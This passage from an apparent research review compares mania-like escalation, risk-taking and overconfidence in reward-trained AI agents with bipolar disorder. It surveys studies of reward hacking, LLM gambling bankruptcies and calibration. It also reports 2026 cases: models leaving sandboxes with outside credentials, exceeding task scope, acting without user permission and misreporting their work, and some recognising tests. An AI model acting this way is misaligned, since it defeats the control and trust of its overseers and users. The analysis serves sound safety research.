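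Comparing only two checkpoints can still mislead. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 prompts, which covered themes such as avoiding shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. A judge model flagged 25.0% of the answers after training on examples, 38.2% after preference training, 46.1% at step 200 of reward training and 11.8% at the end. Reward training therefore appears to raise the rate if the preference-trained model is compared with step 200, but to lower it if the comparison is with the final model.

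A series of checkpoints could also help test proposed mechanisms. In Li and Radulescu's model, for example, confidence rises slowly and then suddenly, a pattern that only repeated measurements could reveal.

With 76 prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. At the peak, the 95% interval runs from 34% to 58%, and a second judge model gave the same verdict as the first on only 55% of the answers.

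Using the same prompts throughout makes the comparison more precise. Between the first and last checkpoints, 13 answers changed from flagged to unflagged and three changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

Testing a model on more prompts cannot make up for having only one training run. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues carried out 210 runs in which the correct switch was rare in the original training data. The models learned to switch for none of the nine rules in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some of them in the other 19. A large test of one trained model might therefore give a precise result that is due to chance in that run. Evaluators should repeat the training where possible, and give some copies the same amount of training with rewards unrelated to their results. If those copies change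 in the same way, the reward for success is not the cause.

### Four rival explanations

#### Low ability

An agent may bet badly because it cannot work out the odds, and the same may be true of patients. *Altered Risk-Taking Behavior in Early-Stage Bipolar Disorder With a History of Psychosis* notes that poor scores on the Iowa Gambling Task may come mainly from problems with learning and working memory. It also cites a meta-analysis of six studies using other gambling tasks, which found no overall increase in risk-taking among patients.

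Erratic choices can also look like a taste for risk. Lasagna, Pleskac and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Modeling of Risk-Taking in Bipolar Disorder*, tested 33 euthymic patients and 33 controls on a task in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns more money but may burst it. The patients behaved less consistently than controls, but only those with a history of substance use disorder had altered loss aversion.

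Evaluators can separate these possibilities in an agent by stating the odds, asking it to calculate the expected return, and repeating each decision several times. They can then estimate how consistent the agent's choices are separately from how much weight it gives losses, as the Expectancy–Valence model does for patients. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* estimated that weight from people's choices between wheels of fortune and found that patients gave losses less weight relative to wins.

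#### A badly specified reward

Suppose an automatic checker gives one point for work it accepts and none for anything else. An agent that admits failure gets no points, while one that falsely claims success gets a point if the claim fools the checker. Because false claims are never penalized and sometimes rewarded, training may encourage overclaiming even if success has no mania-like effect on the agent.

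Evaluators should calculate how much reward each behaviour received during training, then retrain the agent with a penalty for false claims. If the agent stops overclaiming, the original reward probably explains why it did so. If raising the stakes after wins lowered the agent's reward throughout training, a bad reward is a less likely explanation for that behaviour.

#### Imitation of human text

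A language model that keeps raising its bets in a casino scenario may only be continuing the kind of gambling story found in its training text. To test this, evaluators can present the same odds and payoffs as a decision about dividing seed between fields. If the model stops raising the stakes, the casino setting caused the increase.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) calls for such controls in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and sometimes unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. A model told to reach its goal at all costs may likewise escalate simply because it is following instructions.

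Models can also imitate text in their current context. Lee and colleagues tested this by showing models an example game in which the player escalated, and found that imitation explained little of the effect. Copying is a stronger alternative explanation for persistence. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small language models became more likely to repeat a failed command once it was in their transcript, mainly because they could copy its text. Gumaan tested this by following the same command with a message that reported failure, success or neither. If an agent repeats the command as often after the neutral message as after the failure message, copying explains the repetition better than a special disregard for failure does.

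#### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may also behave worse, because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. For example, an agent that recognises that a slot machine is simulated has little reason to protect its imaginary money.

Lim and Neo make their tests more realistic by starting from real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through, then have another model take over the user's side. In 900 such tests, only five transcripts contained a hint of suspicion, and none contained an outright statement that the session was a test.

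However, a model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness a blind spot of any behavioural test. If awareness grows during training, it can also make checkpoints behave differently, so evaluators should measure it at each checkpoint.

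### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks before reward training and the same 100 afterwards. After each attempt, it states whether it succeeded. Evaluators then show it 40 of its errors and record whether it changes its approach. The numbers are invented:

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed successes | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Actual successes | 55 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
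| Gap between claims and results | 15 points | 30 points |
| Changes of approach after an error | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The agent became slightly more successful and much more confident, so its overconfidence doubled. It also changed its approach half as often, a drop of 25 percentage points. If the two sets of 40 are independent, the standard error of that drop is

√[(0.50 × 0.50)/40 + (0.25 × 0.75)/40] = 0.105

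or 10.5 points. The drop is therefore about 2.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 45.5 points. The agent probably did become less responsive, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

Evaluators cannot calculate the uncertainty of the other result, the 15-point rise in overconfidence, from the totals alone, because it depends on which tasks the agent claimed to have completed. If the agent claimed every task it had completed at both checkpoints, the rise is about 2.6 standard errors. If as many of the unclaimed tasks as possible were successes, the rise is only 1.4 standard errors. Evaluators therefore need the results for each task as well as the totals.

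Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If training has no effect, evaluators who run five independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction divides the threshold by five, to 0.01. The drop in changes of approach is 2.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.017, so it passes the usual threshold but not the corrected one.

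After training, an agent's remaining errors may also be harder to respond to, if it has learned to solve the easier tasks. Evaluators can avoid this problem by showing both checkpoints the same prepared errors. They can choose errors where the original approach cannot work, since an agent that sticks with a workable approach after an unlucky failure may be behaving sensibly.

Even a reliable result would be evidence only of greater overconfidence and less adjustment. The example includes no measurements of stakes, goals or repeated attempts, and no control for a reward that encouraged false claims. It also involves only one training run. It would be premature to call the agent mania-like.

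### An agent made mania-like on purpose

If a set of tests finds nothing, that is informative only if the tests can detect a mania-like agent when there is one. One way to check is to try them on an agent that someone has deliberately altered. Prasad's grid agents, which lose reward when few hazards are in view, are a candidate. The altered reward at each step is

r′ = r − w × C

where r is the normal reward, C is the share of known hazards outside the agent's view, and w is the strength of the alteration. If three of four hazards are out of view and w is 0.3, the agent loses 0.225 points on that step.

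Prasad trained ten agents at each of four strengths of the alteration (w) in a grid where the route to the goal passes through a gap in lava. The average death rate was 0 when w was 0.01 or 0.03, 0.26 when it was 0.1, and 0.70 when it was 0.3. The controls were a standard agent, one with random numbers in place of the hazard information and similar signals, one with a bonus for novelty, and one with the normal signals but no penalty. Prasad reports that no control reproduced the mania-like behaviour. But the agents with the novelty bonus reached the goal in only 6% of episodes because they wandered into the lava while exploring, so deaths alone don't show that an agent has the alteration.

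To test recovery, Prasad continued training the most severely affected agents. Their death rate fell to 0.00 without the penalty and was 0.53 with it. The difference is clear, although each condition had only five training runs and the 95% interval for the second figure is wide (± 0.28).

Prasad also combined the mania setting with impulsivity, produced by lowering the discount factor. Mania alone gave death rates of 0.70 and 0.82 at the two highest strengths, but adding either of two levels of impulsivity reduced both to zero. Prasad attributes this to the several committed steps an agent needs to reach the lava, which a short-sighted agent won't take. This leads to the prediction that impulsivity makes manic risk-taking less deadly in people.

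The evidence for that prediction is weak. The results for the combined settings include death rates but not how often the agents reached the goal, so a low death rate could come from agents that stood still. The death rate of 0.70 occurred at a strength of 0.1, but the same strength gave a rate of only 0.26 in the main experiment. Human impulsivity also includes acting without thinking, which a lower discount factor does not represent.

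A more basic problem is that the alteration penalises safety instead of making rewards seem larger. The reward for reaching the goal stays the same, and success does not make the next reward more attractive. At the highest strength, an agent loses 1.2 points over four steps with no hazards in view, more than it would gain by reaching the goal in standard versions of these grids. Entering the lava ends the episode and therefore the penalty, so some agents may have entered it because they would have lost more points by continuing.

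The choice of measure weakens the case further. Before the experiments, Prasad chose two main measures for mania: how often agents went for the risky goal and how close they stayed to threats. The headline result uses death rate instead. No agents died at any strength in the grid designed to offer a choice between a risky and a safe goal. Prasad also planned to analyse only runs with at least 50% success, which is hard to reconcile with average death rates of 0.70 and, in two other grids, 1.00.

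Prasad tested whether the behaviour depended on the particular penalty by scrambling the information it was based on while keeping the penalty the same size. This eliminated the avoidance in agents with the anxiety setting. The effect was weaker for mania. The test could not reveal a difference in the lava-gap grid, where the agents' distance from the lava barely varied.

The agents also have no self-monitoring, and nothing in their design corresponds to intact or impaired insight. They don't predict or report their own success, and nobody shows them their errors, so the last two tests in the table of signs cannot be applied to them.

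Prasad's agent is therefore more useful as an example of a badly specified reward. A good set of tests should show that it is reckless but does not take more risk after a win, because w does not change with success. To check that the tests can detect a mania-like process, researchers could build an agent whose perceived rewards grow after recent successes, as in Eldar and Niv's model, and let it choose its own stakes. They could also give it an accurate count of its successes, then vary how much that count influences its next decision.

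## Escalation and risk-taking in reward-trained agents

Researchers have mostly tested agents for escalation and risk-taking while studying something else, such as reward hacking or gambling. Their experiments bear on the first three signs in the table: rising stakes, expanding plans and persistence with a failing scheme. Only the earliest experiments vary the amount of reward optimisation while keeping everything else the same. Later experiments on language models produce behaviour closer to that of manic patients, but they compare prompts or finished models, so they can't show that reward training caused the behaviour.

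### When more optimisation makes things worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed "proxy" rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a "true" reward, which represented what the designer wanted. With five of the nine proxies, agents with larger neural networks earned less true reward.

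In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed as a proxy. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to slow down and greatly outnumbered the cars trying to join. But the average journey took longer because the people on the slip road were stuck.

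With four of the proxies, the true reward fell abruptly at the network size where agents began to follow a different strategy. Pan and colleagues found this by comparing separately trained agents. Li and Radulescu's simulated agent also changed suddenly, but its confidence rose uncontrollably during a single training run.

A fall in true reward isn't always a sign of recklessness. In the outbreak simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Some health officials would call this good policy. The larger networks scored worse only because the true reward also included a penalty for the political backlash from restricting people before many were visibly ill.

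Most of these results show what a more capable agent does with a flawed reward, which is not quite the same as the effect of reward training. An experiment with Riverraid comes closer to showing that effect. Its proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. The extra training caused this decline by making the agents better at earning the score the designers had chosen, not by making them raise their stakes after each success.

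### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model hard against a reward model, a network that predicts people's preferences. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preference labels for about 90,000 pairs of answers. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

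They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score followed a simple curve in each case:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel them; both depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, and beyond that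 the trained model scores lower than the original.

The best-of-n result matters most for a comparison with mania. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model's weights, so it involves no learning from prediction errors, no momentum and no growing confidence. The gold score still falls, so strong selection on a flawed score is enough to cause the decline.

Some of the gap between the two scores is due to luck. Suppose the proxy score equals an answer's real quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. An answer that scores two points above average will then be only one point above average in real quality, on average. This looks like overconfidence, but with well-behaved noise, real quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. Since the gold score fell, the proxies must also have had flaws that became worse at the extremes.

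Gao and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of reward optimisation well, because the initial model and the reward stay the same while the amount of optimisation grows. It also qualifies the finding that more capable agents do worse, by showing that greater capability does not always bring more reward hacking. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the initial model, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. However, the experiment compared only two sizes, whereas Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

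How far optimisation can safely go depends partly on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the permitted divergence, or d². Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M. The model can then usefully move twice as far in terms of K, but the gain rises by only about 41%.

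Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. This is hard to dispute for real human preferences, since researchers need a gold score to draw Gao and colleagues' curves. Aouad and colleagues' formula indicates how the limit should grow with more data, but doesn't give its exact value for a particular model.

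### Six language models at a slot machine

Lee and colleagues tested a behavior much closer to a clinical sign. Six language models each started with $100 and could bet on a slot machine or stop. Every bet lost a tenth of its value on average, so a player who wanted to keep the money should have stopped at once. In half the games each bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100.

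The prompt could also include any combination of five additions: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a suggestion that there was a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule. In a second task, presented as an investment game, the models chose between a safe exit and three losing gambles, with or without an instruction to set a goal.

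The table gives the share of games that ended in bankruptcy:

| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, chosen bets | Investment, no goal | Investment, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
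| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Part of the difference in slot-machine bankruptcies arises because it takes a long run of bad luck to lose $100 in $10 bets. Lee and colleagues therefore gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, free choice still raised the bankruptcy rate at all four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

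A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B helps to explain why. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, and in 5% when it chose one stake at the start and had to keep it. When it could choose a new stake of up to $70 each round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, even though its average bet was only $31. It usually stopped after a round or two in the first two versions, but played about 16 rounds in the third. Continued play contributed more to its bankruptcies than the size of its bets did, so in the table of signs this behavior is closer to carrying on with a failing scheme than to reckless staking.

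### Wins, losses and moving targets

When models chose their own bets, they raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win, with any fall counted as zero. The larger rise after losses seems to be evidence against the models resembling manic patients in the way the reward theory predicts, which would have led them to raise their stakes after wins.

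But the balance changes too, so these percentages have the same flaw as the loss-chasing measure. Suppose a model has $100 and bets $20. After a loss it has $80, and a 58% rise in the share it bets means a bet of about $25. After a win it has $140, and a 28% rise means a bet of about $36. In dollars, the model in this example raises its bet more after the win. The published averages aren't enough to determine how the models behaved, but they don't rule out escalation driven by winning. Lee and colleagues also found that some models tended to escalate after wins while others kept playing whatever happened.

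The results on goals are more suggestive. When asked to set a target, the models raised it during play in 25 to 37% of games, counting only goals they had stated outright. Without that instruction the rate was about zero, partly because they seldom stated a goal. A stricter count, which covered four models, included only increases made after the balance had reached the existing target, and the instruction still increased the rate in all four. The reward theory predicts this sequence of reaching a goal and then setting a higher one, but both learning models in the mania literature leave it out.

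The models also took more risk when instructed to set a goal. In the investment game, they chose the gamble with the widest spread of results 38 to 42% of the time with the instruction and 26 to 32% without it. An instruction to maximise reward had no clear effect on bankruptcy in this game, so that instruction alone does not explain the models' recklessness.

### A tendency, or gamblers' talk?

The models often wrote about winning back losses, as gamblers do. Lee and colleagues searched the replies for such phrases and found more per game in five of the six models when the models could choose their bets, and in all six when they had a goal. But a keyword search doesn't show whether a model endorses an idea. In one reply that Lee and colleagues list as typical of loss recovery, a model mentions the temptation to bet more, then warns that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds".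 The search would count this as loss-chasing language even though the model argues against chasing losses.

Showing models an example game had a small effect overall. When it chose its own bets, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after a cautious example and 52% after an escalating one, but none of the other models changed clearly. The small effect rules out only imitation of the example in the prompt. Models could still be imitating the many gambling stories in their original training text.

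LLaMA's results are consistent with that explanation. It went bankrupt in 72% of slot-machine games where it chose its bets, but in only 7 to 11% of investment games. This is not a clean test because the tasks differ in rules as well as wording, but a general tendency to take risks should have been more visible in both.

The prompt also strongly affected bankruptcy rates. Across four models whose results Lee and colleagues pooled, bankruptcy when models chose their bets rose from 11.5% with none of the five prompt additions to 59% with all of them. In another experiment, they told models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. Bankruptcy when models chose their bets fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini and from 15% to zero in Gemma. LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of games, compared with 82% without the advice. The advice included both the average outcome and a goal,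 so either could have helped. But since two sentences can nearly eliminate the behaviour in some models, it looks more like a response to the situation than a lasting drive.

Lee and colleagues also studied the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma. They calculated the difference between each model's activity before unusually bold bets and before unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it was deciding made both models bet more, and removing it made them bet less. Random patterns of equal size did not have this effect. The pattern that the researchers had used to predict the size of bets did not have it either, so an internal signal that predicts risk-taking does not necessarily control it.

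This shows that the bold-betting pattern influences bets, but not where the pattern came from, because a model that was only continuing a gambler's story would also need some internal difference between a bold character and a cautious one. The pattern also transferred only partly between tasks. When the researchers applied patterns from one task to others in Gemma, seven of ten combinations worked as predicted, one short of the pass mark of eight set beforehand.

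Lee and colleagues varied the prompts and betting rules rather than the training, so none of these experiments isolates the effect of reward training. The experiments do show that language models can escalate under some conditions, and that the freedom to revise a bet or a goal has a large effect on escalation.

### From balance to a single quantity

Casinos encourage escalation, so a test in which more is clearly worse is useful. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, kept quantities in balance. In one task, the model had to hold two levels near their targets while both drifted at random, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. Each trial lasted 100 steps, and after every step the model received the current levels and a reward that fell if either level was too high or too low.

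Both models managed a single level well. With two levels, they often began sensibly and then pushed one far beyond its target while neglecting the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had let the second level climb about 300 units too high by step 30. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the level was almost 11,000 units above its target.

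The model may have kept increasing its additions because it was continuing a number pattern. The additions went up in fives, and a language model that has just written 15, 20 and 25 is likely to write 30. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this self-imitation drift and propose it as one of several explanations. It is a simpler explanation than a process like mania, though the model's growing effort and lack of response to bad results resemble an exaggerated form of mania.

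Another of their tasks shows how such a pattern can begin with a sensible decision. At each step, the model divided ten units between two goods, both with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with less of the first good, so it moved from an even split to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, then 8 and 2. By then the totals were almost equal, and it should have returned to an even split. Instead it moved to 9 and 1, then 10 and 0, and stayed there until the end, finishing with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second.

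In another trial, GPT-4o mini moved from an even split to 0 and 10 in five steps, although every step worsened the imbalance and its prompt hinted that balance mattered. The drift therefore did not require an early success that encouraged the model to go too far, as a reader who expects mania might assume. Both trials did contain a regular sequence of numbers that the model could have copied. Pihlakas and Kuriakose could test the copying explanation by showing the model only the current levels and hiding its previous choices. If it still drifted, copying could not be the reason.

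Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that reward training may leave models with a default assumption that more is better. Testing this would require comparing the models with their versions from before reward training, which the study did not do. They ran each task only ten times per model, and some runs went well to the end. They also present selected failures rather than overall failure rates, so the study shows that runaway maximisation can happen in very simple tasks, but not how common it is.

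### Deployed models in 2026

By late 2026, companies were selling models far more capable than the ones in these experiments and letting them work for long periods on real computers. Developers' tests of these systems seldom involve betting. They mostly check for another sign in the table, whether an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do.

Anthropic tests whether a model will stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, by deliberately weakening the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November.

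The higher figure is surprising because, when Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic judged its overall level of misaligned behaviour to be low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both results can be right, since a low average over many kinds of behaviour may include a high rate in one kind of situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 35%).

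Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to lapses in the company's own security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is the closest parallel in these reports to the excessive goal pursuit of mania, although a manic patient typically takes on new goals, whereas a model of this kind keeps the goal it has and disregards the limits around it.

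OpenAI, by contrast, cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, a month before its planned release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes two areas in which the model was worse than its predecessor. The model continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had done. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

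### What a large change between versions implies

The rate of overreach in Anthropic's sandbox test fell by a factor of more than twelve from one version to the next, a change that would be hard to achieve if reward training always produced a strong tendency to overreach. Mythos 5.2 was no less able to misbehave, since Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. GPT-6.1 Astra also became more capable, but it overreached more. A more capable model can evidently overreach more or less than its predecessor, which suggests that the details of the training matter more than the mere fact that a model learned from reward.

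That inference depends on the test measuring the same thing in both versions, which is open to some doubt. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic therefore considers its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the underlying tendency had stayed at 39% and the model had held back completely whenever it suspected a test, it would have had to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down to 3.1%. Much less frequent suspicion could still explain part of the drop.

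The improvement could also be narrow. Training a model to leave outside credentials alone might do little to stop it from overspending a budget or enlarging a project. The published rates don't show whether the model became more restrained in general or only learned to respect sandbox limits.

Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because the two models have different weights and may differ in data, rewards and safety training. Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor doesn't isolate it either. A manic patient who recovers is still the same person, so the difference between two model versions is not much like the difference between that patient's manic and recovered states.

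## Whether reward-trained agents notice and correct their errors

An agent that exceeds its instructions or keeps playing a losing game may have missed the signs of failure, or it may have noticed them and continued anyway. The four levels of error monitoring used for patients help distinguish these cases. In an agent, detection means finding a mistake in its own work before anyone points it out. The outcome level is whether the agent registers a failed test or a rejection as a failure. An agent registers information if the information changes its output or if researchers can find it in the agent's internal activity. Adjustment is whether the agent then does something different, and insight is whether its claims about its own success match its results.

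Reward training seems to affect these levels differently. Insight, in the form of stated confidence, is the easiest to analyse because simple arithmetic shows what a given reward encourages.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward leaves confidence untrained

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and also states its confidence. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns 0.6 points on average whether it states 60% or 95% confidence, so the reward doesn't directly favour either. Stated confidence can still drift, because training changes weights that affect everything the model writes, but the reward does nothing to make it accurate. The reward also favours guessing, because "I don't know" earns nothing and even a wild guess is sometimes correct.

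Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward by subtracting the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts. If the true success rate is 0.6, the average cost of each claim is

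stating 0.6: (0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.24

stating 0.95: (0.6 × 0.05²) + (0.4 × 0.95²) = 0.3625

Overclaiming lowers the penalty a little when the answer is right and raises it a lot when the answer is wrong. If a model states confidence q and its true success rate is p, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model can reduce only the last term, which falls to zero when it honestly reports q = p.

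If the penalty were the whole reward, a model would learn to avoid it by giving answers it can tell are wrong, with zero confidence. With the point for correctness included, an honest answer earns p² on average, or 0.36 in the example, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. Not every scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared gap, the honest answer in the example would earn about −0.07, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

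### Calibration before and after reward training

Damani and colleagues trained copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of reward. One set trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Another set trained on mathematics problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. An error of zero means that average confidence matched accuracy in every group.

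| Training and test questions | Measure | Before reward training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other question sets | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
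| | Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other question sets | Accuracy | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| | Calibration error | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

In these results, ordinary reward training, which is often said to make models overconfident, made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions but better on the kind the model had trained on. The model's confidence helps explain both changes. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so before training on HotpotQA the model's average confidence was at most about 93%. After ordinary reward training, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on both kinds of question, and stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones at all, as we would expect if the model claimed to be certain of almost everything.

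Confidence apparently rose to its ceiling everywhere, while accuracy rose substantially only on the trained task, so the gap between them narrowed on that task and widened on other questions. A test for mania-like overconfidence is meant to detect this widening, which also resembles the way people prone to hypomania let success at one thing raise their expectations of others. But the increase was small compared with the overconfidence present before any reward. The model was also not asked for its confidence during ordinary reward training, so the simplest explanation is that nothing in training kept its stated confidence in line with its accuracy.

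The confidence penalty worked well on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy, but helped less on unfamiliar ones. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to unfamiliar questions could add up to more than 100%.

Rewarding a model for judging its uncertainty accurately helped much more than telling it to think about its uncertainty. When the model trained with the ordinary reward had to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. The later *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the squared gap from the correctness reward, and uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

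### Agents predicting their own success

Unlike a model answering a question, an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone learns whether it has succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. They asked fresh copies of each model how likely the work was to succeed. Some copies saw only the task and the existing code, some reviewed the finished work, and some were told to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating.

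| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted on review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The reviewers were overconfident and poor at picking out the failures. Given one success and one failure, they would have rated the success higher only 51 to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The copies that had seen only the task did slightly better for all three models, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident. In one case where the code failed, a copy that had seen only the task named the main risk and gave a 45% chance of success, while a reviewer that saw the tidy code gave 82%.

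Other copies of Claude estimated the chance of success while the work was still under way. Their average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which was below the true success rate. This is the opposite of confidence that grows with progress. However, the estimates fell more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so a larger drop did not indicate that a task would fail.

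The study tested finished models, all from around the end of 2025, so it can't show whether reward training caused the overconfidence. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the results, because in a smaller comparison both GPT and Gemini gave higher estimates to GPT's work than to Gemini's.

### The same mistake in a model's own text and in someone else's

A model with poor confidence estimates may still be able to find its mistakes, but early research suggested that models often couldn't. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, which found that language models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after trying. Another 2024 paper found that performance on planning tasks collapsed when models criticised their own plans.

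These failures were ambiguous, because a model that leaves an error alone may lack the knowledge to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested for this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, a model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but ended its reply without a correction when the claim had been inserted there.

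Tsui's measure of the difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model scores 0% if it corrects errors in its own text as often as it corrects the user's, and 100% if it never corrects its own. The 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning averaged 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, and the models could evidently correct many of these errors, because they did so when the user made them.

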